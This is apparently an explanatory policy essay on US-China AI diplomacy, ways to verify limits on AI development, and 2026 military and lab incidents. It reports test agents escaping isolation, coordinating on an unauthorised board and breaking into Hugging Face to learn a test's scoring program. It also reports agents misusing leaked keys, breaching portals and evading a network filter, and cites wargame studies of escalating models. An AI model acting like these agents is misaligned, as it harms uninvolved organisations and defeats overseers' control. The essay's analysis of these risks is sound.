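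The summit set no limit on training, compute or the pace of research, and arranged no inspections. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments do not even use the same name for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese account still calls it AI.

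The United States and China both confirmed another session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report from 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place, and neither government was known to have announced a result.

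Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on military decisions. Bessent has said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that the rule covers only "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a drone could still choose and attack a single vehicle by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to Mint, Trump also said that he and Xi both want regulations. On the same day, he told Pacific leaders that he opposed globalist regulation. Trump and Xi will have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

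### What each limit would leave to check

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The buildings, substations and cooling plant are visible from space. But a site with 760 H100s, the threshold for the new American rule on remote access, draws only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building.

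| Limit | What someone would have to check | Evidence visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | How many chips a developer has, and how it divides them between research and customers | Good for the total, poor for the division |
| Wait before automated research | Whether a new model is helping to build the next one | Almost none |
| Delay before release | When a company finished a model, and when outsiders got it | Good for the release date, poor for the rest |
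| Ban on a military use | What the software did and what a human decided | Almost none |
| Halt above some level of ability | That nobody is training a larger model, openly or in secret | Good for very large runs |

How a company divides its computing power between research and serving customers is hard to check because the computation can be nearly identical. A model that answers a customer's programming question does much the same work as one that generates programming examples to train its successor. Telling the two apart requires someone inside the company to see where the answers go.

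A halt gets harder to check every year. MIRI's lower estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month run that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,000 chips for the same three months next year. Inspectors who looked only for sites of the original size would miss it.

Military use leaves the least evidence. An army can run a finished model on a handful of servers inside a closed headquarters, and the servers look the same whether the model is writing fuel orders or choosing targets. Even a complete record of human approvals would prove little, because one officer could approve 500 strikes in a 12-hour shift by spending less than 90 seconds on each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the two governments define which decisions humans must keep, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's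 recommendations. A definition would help honest commanders, but no foreign inspector could tell whether commanders followed it.

### How verification would work

Each method covers a weakness of another, so most serious proposals combine several.

A registry of advanced AI chips could begin at the factories, since only a few can make them. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report a sale or a move. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a company had secretly moved 10% of its chips elsewhere, a sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing them all (0.9⁵⁰). If it had moved 1%, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it, which is the confidence they usually want.

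Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers, and export licences record some buyers, but no international registry of chips exists. Inspectors sampling from a registry couldn't find chips that were never listed. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in December that he believes people are smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. A registry would require Beijing to declare any smuggled chips and open Huawei's production to foreign accountants.

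*Data-centre inspection.* Intelligence agencies can already use satellites to look for large data centres and compare them with a country's declared list. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and examine the cables between them. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, so a site with only slow links between small groups of chips is better suited to running models for customers than to training them. Slow links will become a less reliable sign as developers learn to train across distant sites with less communication.

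No country today lets a rival inspect its data centres. An inspector might learn about a centre's military customers or find a way to steal model parameters. Chemical weapons inspectors deal with a similar problem by letting the host cover equipment that is irrelevant to the treaty. That could work for counting chips, but it would hardly work for finding out what the chips are computing.

On-chip reporting could do some of this without a site visit. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, including travel in both directions, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers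 track their chips this way. Reports on what a chip is computing are still mostly a research proposal. They would need hardware that resists tampering by a government that has the chip in its laboratory. China's reaction to the H20 also suggests that it would not trust an American design.

Checks on declared training runs go furthest. The best-known design comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and works roughly as follows:

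1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The fingerprint does not reveal the parameters, but changes if anyone alters them.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages.
3. An inspector picks a few of the stored fingerprints at random, and the developer has to show which stage of which declared run produced each one.
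4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of training from one saved copy and checks that it leads to the next.
5. The inspector adds up the computation in all the declared runs. If it is much less than the registered chips could have done, the developer has to account for the rest.

The inspector repeats only a small part of the run, so the check takes little computing power. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and the check has to allow for that without leaving room to cheat. Researchers have tested parts of the idea on small models. The European Union's AI Act already has a simpler requirement. Developers who sell there must notify officials about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but nobody repeats the training to verify what they declare.

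Dodge and Hochberg were therefore too pessimistic, at least about large training runs, when they wrote that nobody can inspect computing time or electricity. Their claim is more plausible for the use of finished models. Even for training, the United States and China could not rely on these tools immediately if they signed an agreement now.

### Slowing only with an agreement

The argument for waiting until China agrees is that a company or country that slows down first gives something up and gets nothing in return, and that past cheating on arms treaties makes a promise without inspections nearly worthless. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that one side slows down only if it believes the other will too. He compares the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough for rivals to discuss limits.

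Inspections would not have to be perfect, however. Suppose an agreement freezes both countries' AI development while the United States is nine months ahead, and China hides a tenth of its chips in a secret project. By Parrack's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the project would advance at about 32% of China's normal speed (√0.1). It would need more than two years to catch up, which gives inspectors and spies a long time to find it, though automated research could shorten that considerably. An agreement that sets a common ceiling instead is easier for Beijing to accept, but it needs better inspections because China would already be level with the United States when it began to cheat.

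Waiting for an agreement also gives Beijing a veto over American safety measures. The talks so far have produced a hotline that nobody has publicly defined and an oral understanding about military decisions. If very capable models arrive in 2027 or 2028, a treaty with working inspections may well come too late.

### Slowing alone

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its companies on its own, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy. This requires no trust and no inspectors. For example, if the United States started nine months ahead and halved its speed for a year while China kept its full speed, the lead would shrink to three months of progress. If having fewer models to copy cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead would be six months. The size of that effect is uncertain, since model developers disagree about how much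 China gains from copying.

The effect might be large in programming, which matters most for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most in this area. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies that Anthropic disclosed in February were about programming. But a Chinese company that lost access to new American models could still improve its own models through reinforcement learning.

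China would not stop, however. It could still copy existing American models, and if it caught up, nothing in this mechanism would prevent it from moving ahead on its own. An American slowdown would also slow China less if the new American defences against distillation hold. On this argument, a slowdown of a few months by the United States alone looks defensible, but one of one or two years does not, unless the American lead is much larger than most researchers think.

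The United States could slow alone and limit the risk by tracking its lead over China. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, and AISI and its American counterpart already test them within weeks. Washington could announce that its companies will return to full speed if the measured lead falls below, say, four months. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, because it would be testing what Chinese models can do, not whether China was keeping a promise. This would work only while Chinese companies keep publishing. If Beijing told them to keep their best models private, or secretly trained one for its armed forces, Washington would still measure a comfortable lead after losing it.

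## What moving fast costs in security

Events in 2026 give some idea of the dangers of moving as fast as Hegseth wants. A chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, a hurried bombing campaign hit a school, and AI agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies. Slowing frontier AI development might have reduced some of these harms but would have had little effect on others.

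### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with the incident.

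An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

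The formatting probably mattered as much as the original mistake. A finished report looks as if someone has already asked the questions that readers would ask about a rough note reading "the chatbot thinks these are nuclear parts."

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the affair caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. However, an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous.

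This may not have been an isolated error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. One source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

### The school in Minab

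On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

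The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not published it by mid-October, when Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The mistake began with the main American target database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late.

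Accounts conflict on AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) concluded from interviews with former officials and others that people had made the mistake. The compound had probably been on a target list for years, and using software to compare old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, might have revealed the school.

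Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. They said some staff at Central Command had relied on the AI in Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

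Three sources gave CNN yet another account, which The New Arab relays in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency". This could fit with the other account if some staff ignored the warnings while others assumed the software had found no problem.

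The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this reporting establishes that AI decided to strike the school. It is also unclear whether Maven or Claude helped put the site on the first day's list, or whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence behind it. The most likely explanation is that people made the original error and AI helped it go uncorrected, by letting a small staff process a very long list and by making them feel that someone or something had checked it. A slower campaign might also have hit the school, since several earlier reviews had failed to correct the record, but it would have given reviewers more time to notice the playground.

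Hitting targets quickly did not win the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Although the article's title blames AI, former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had mostly worked as intended.

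### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is psychologists' term for giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. People may act on a wrong suggestion, as the analyst did with the ship's cargo, or miss a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm, as officials say happened at Minab.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this effect in a laboratory experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students watched instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but sometimes failed to. When it failed, those students caught about 59% of the events, while students with no aid caught about 97%, although everyone's instruments showed the same information. Trained officers may do better than students, but they also work under more pressure.

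Greater accuracy can make the bias worse. If software is right about 98% of targets, a reviewer who checks 50 in a shift will find one error on average. If it improves to 99.9%, the reviewer will find one every 20 shifts, on average, and most people would stop looking carefully long before then. Kane and Chaudhry see a particular danger in language models, because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks like an expert's work.

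### What 30 days leaves out

Armed forces learn through testing when their staff should distrust a system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the old "test now, deploy forever" approach does not work for generative models, which do many jobs and change constantly.

Rare errors take a lot of testing to find. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 intelligence summaries, testers need about 3,000 summaries with no serious mistakes. A computer can produce those overnight, but someone has to check each one against the evidence. At 20 minutes per summary, that takes 1,000 hours, or about a month for six analysts. This covers one task and one model, and the testers have to start again if they find a mistake and the developer changes the model.

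Some problems appear only after people have used a model for a while. Testers need more than a week to learn whether an analyst who has had 200 good answers from a chatbot will check the next one, though a week is enough to measure how often the chatbot misreads a cargo manifest. They also need to know what happens when an enemy plants false information online for the model to find, or when one program passes a wrong answer to another.

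Hegseth made testing harder in May 2025 when he cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 staff to 46. The Pentagon requires new models within 30 days of release, but it does not have to use them for dangerous work that soon. Officials could let staff write memos with a new model immediately and wait longer before using it for targeting. That would keep much of the benefit of speed, since most users do office work.

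### The attack on Hugging Face

The ship and school incidents involved models that armed forces were already using. OpenAI's accident in July happened at an earlier stage, while the company was testing what its agents could do in cyber operations.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. So the agents broke into another company while trying to do well on a test, without anyone having given them a hostile goal.

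On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A developer does not have useful control of a system if it learns of an attack by that system after the victim does.

Parrack lists other incidents in which agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, pulled data from the US Census Bureau with access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of possible misbehaviour. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

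None of these incidents is known to have seriously damaged a country's defences. But the Pentagon plans to use agents for battle management and buys models from the same companies. An agent that treats a network boundary as an obstacle to its task would be much more dangerous inside a military network than on a wiki.

### Could a steadier pace cost nothing?

OpenAI also lost time. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it again paused work on its most capable models after an agent got around a network filter. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

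Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could cause no delay. Whether that is right depends on how much time is lost to such accidents and how many of them a slower pace would prevent. Suppose a company at full speed loses six weeks a year to pauses, which leaves 46 weeks of research. A company that never had to pause could get equally far at 88% of full speed. By Parrack's rule that speed grows with the square root of compute, it would need 78% as much research compute.

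If the slower pace prevented only half of the lost time, the company could give up just 12% of its research compute before it fell behind. The AI Futures Project's cap would require a much larger cut. A company that cut its research compute tenfold would work at about 32% of its former speed, so it would break even only if it had been losing about 36 weeks a year to accidents.

The six-week figure also favors Parrack's argument, because OpenAI's August pause covered only some training, and the company had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for AISI to test by December. A slower company might not have avoided the break-in either. The same agents would presumably have done the same thing unless the company had used the extra time to seal the leaky test environment. One company's experience is weak evidence that even mild pacing would make up for the delay it causes.

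Parrack's better argument is that a developer's accidents harm others. Hugging Face and the organisations that OpenAI notified had to deal with break-ins they had no part in causing. A slowdown that delayed OpenAI by a few weeks could still benefit the country if it prevented a worse accident.

### Language models in simulated crises

Moving fast could also lead a government into a war it did not want. Researchers have studied this risk by asking language models to play national leaders.

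In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. Nuclear strikes were rare, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was especially prone to them, which suggests that such training can reduce the danger.

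In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

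These results are alarming but hard to apply. The experiment included only 21 games, and the designer chose the scenarios and the options. The models had been trained on novels and strategy games as well as diplomatic history, and nobody would die if they chose badly. People may also use nuclear weapons in a game when they would never do so in office, and Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison.

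*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were fairly similar overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists made little difference to its choices, which suggests that a sentence of instructions may not be enough to control a model's advice.

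A tired military staff might ask a language model for five options, get five that all involve force, and not consider any others. This is a more realistic danger than a model deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, which no government is known to allow. Each new model may also behave differently, so tests on GPT-5.2 are weak evidence of how the models that armed forces use next year will behave.

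### What supporters of speed reply

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and military databases still listed the embassy at an old address. This is very close to what went wrong in Minab. Anyone who blames AI for a bad strike has to show that people working without it would have done better.

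Supporters of speed can also argue that AI will spare civilians. Since the strike on the school, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This kind of check would probably have helped at Minab if staff had acted on it. But software can be worse than people at recognising things. Military Times cites 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for analysts.

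Even a more accurate system can kill more civilians if commanders use it to strike more often. A staff that misidentifies 1% of 250 targets a day makes two or three mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but the staff approves 1,000 targets a day, the staff makes five. AI reduces the number of mistakes only if commanders spend some of the time it saves on checking, and in Iran they seem to have spent most of it on more strikes.

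Testing can go faster too. Officials already ask companies for a month of early access. If military testers shared that access, they would have about 60 days instead of 30 without delaying anything. But they would still need enough analysts to check the answers.

The most important reply is that these problems call for better assurance that systems are safe to use rather than slower research. This is largely right for the ship and the school. Halting frontier AI development would not have changed the analyst's chatbot or Central Command's database. Labelling AI-generated findings, connecting the databases and restoring the civilian-harm teams would all have helped more, and none of these would reduce the United States' lead over China. Slower releases would help only if the Pentagon hired enough testers to use the extra time.

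The reply is much weaker when the risk is loss of control. Neither military testing nor a delay before public release could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped inside OpenAI's own research programme. Better isolation is the most direct remedy, and a company can build it without slowing down if it is willing to spend the money. But isolation has to keep up with what models can do, and in July it did not. Capping research compute, or waiting before new models take part in automated research, would give security teams more time to catch up before the next model arrives.
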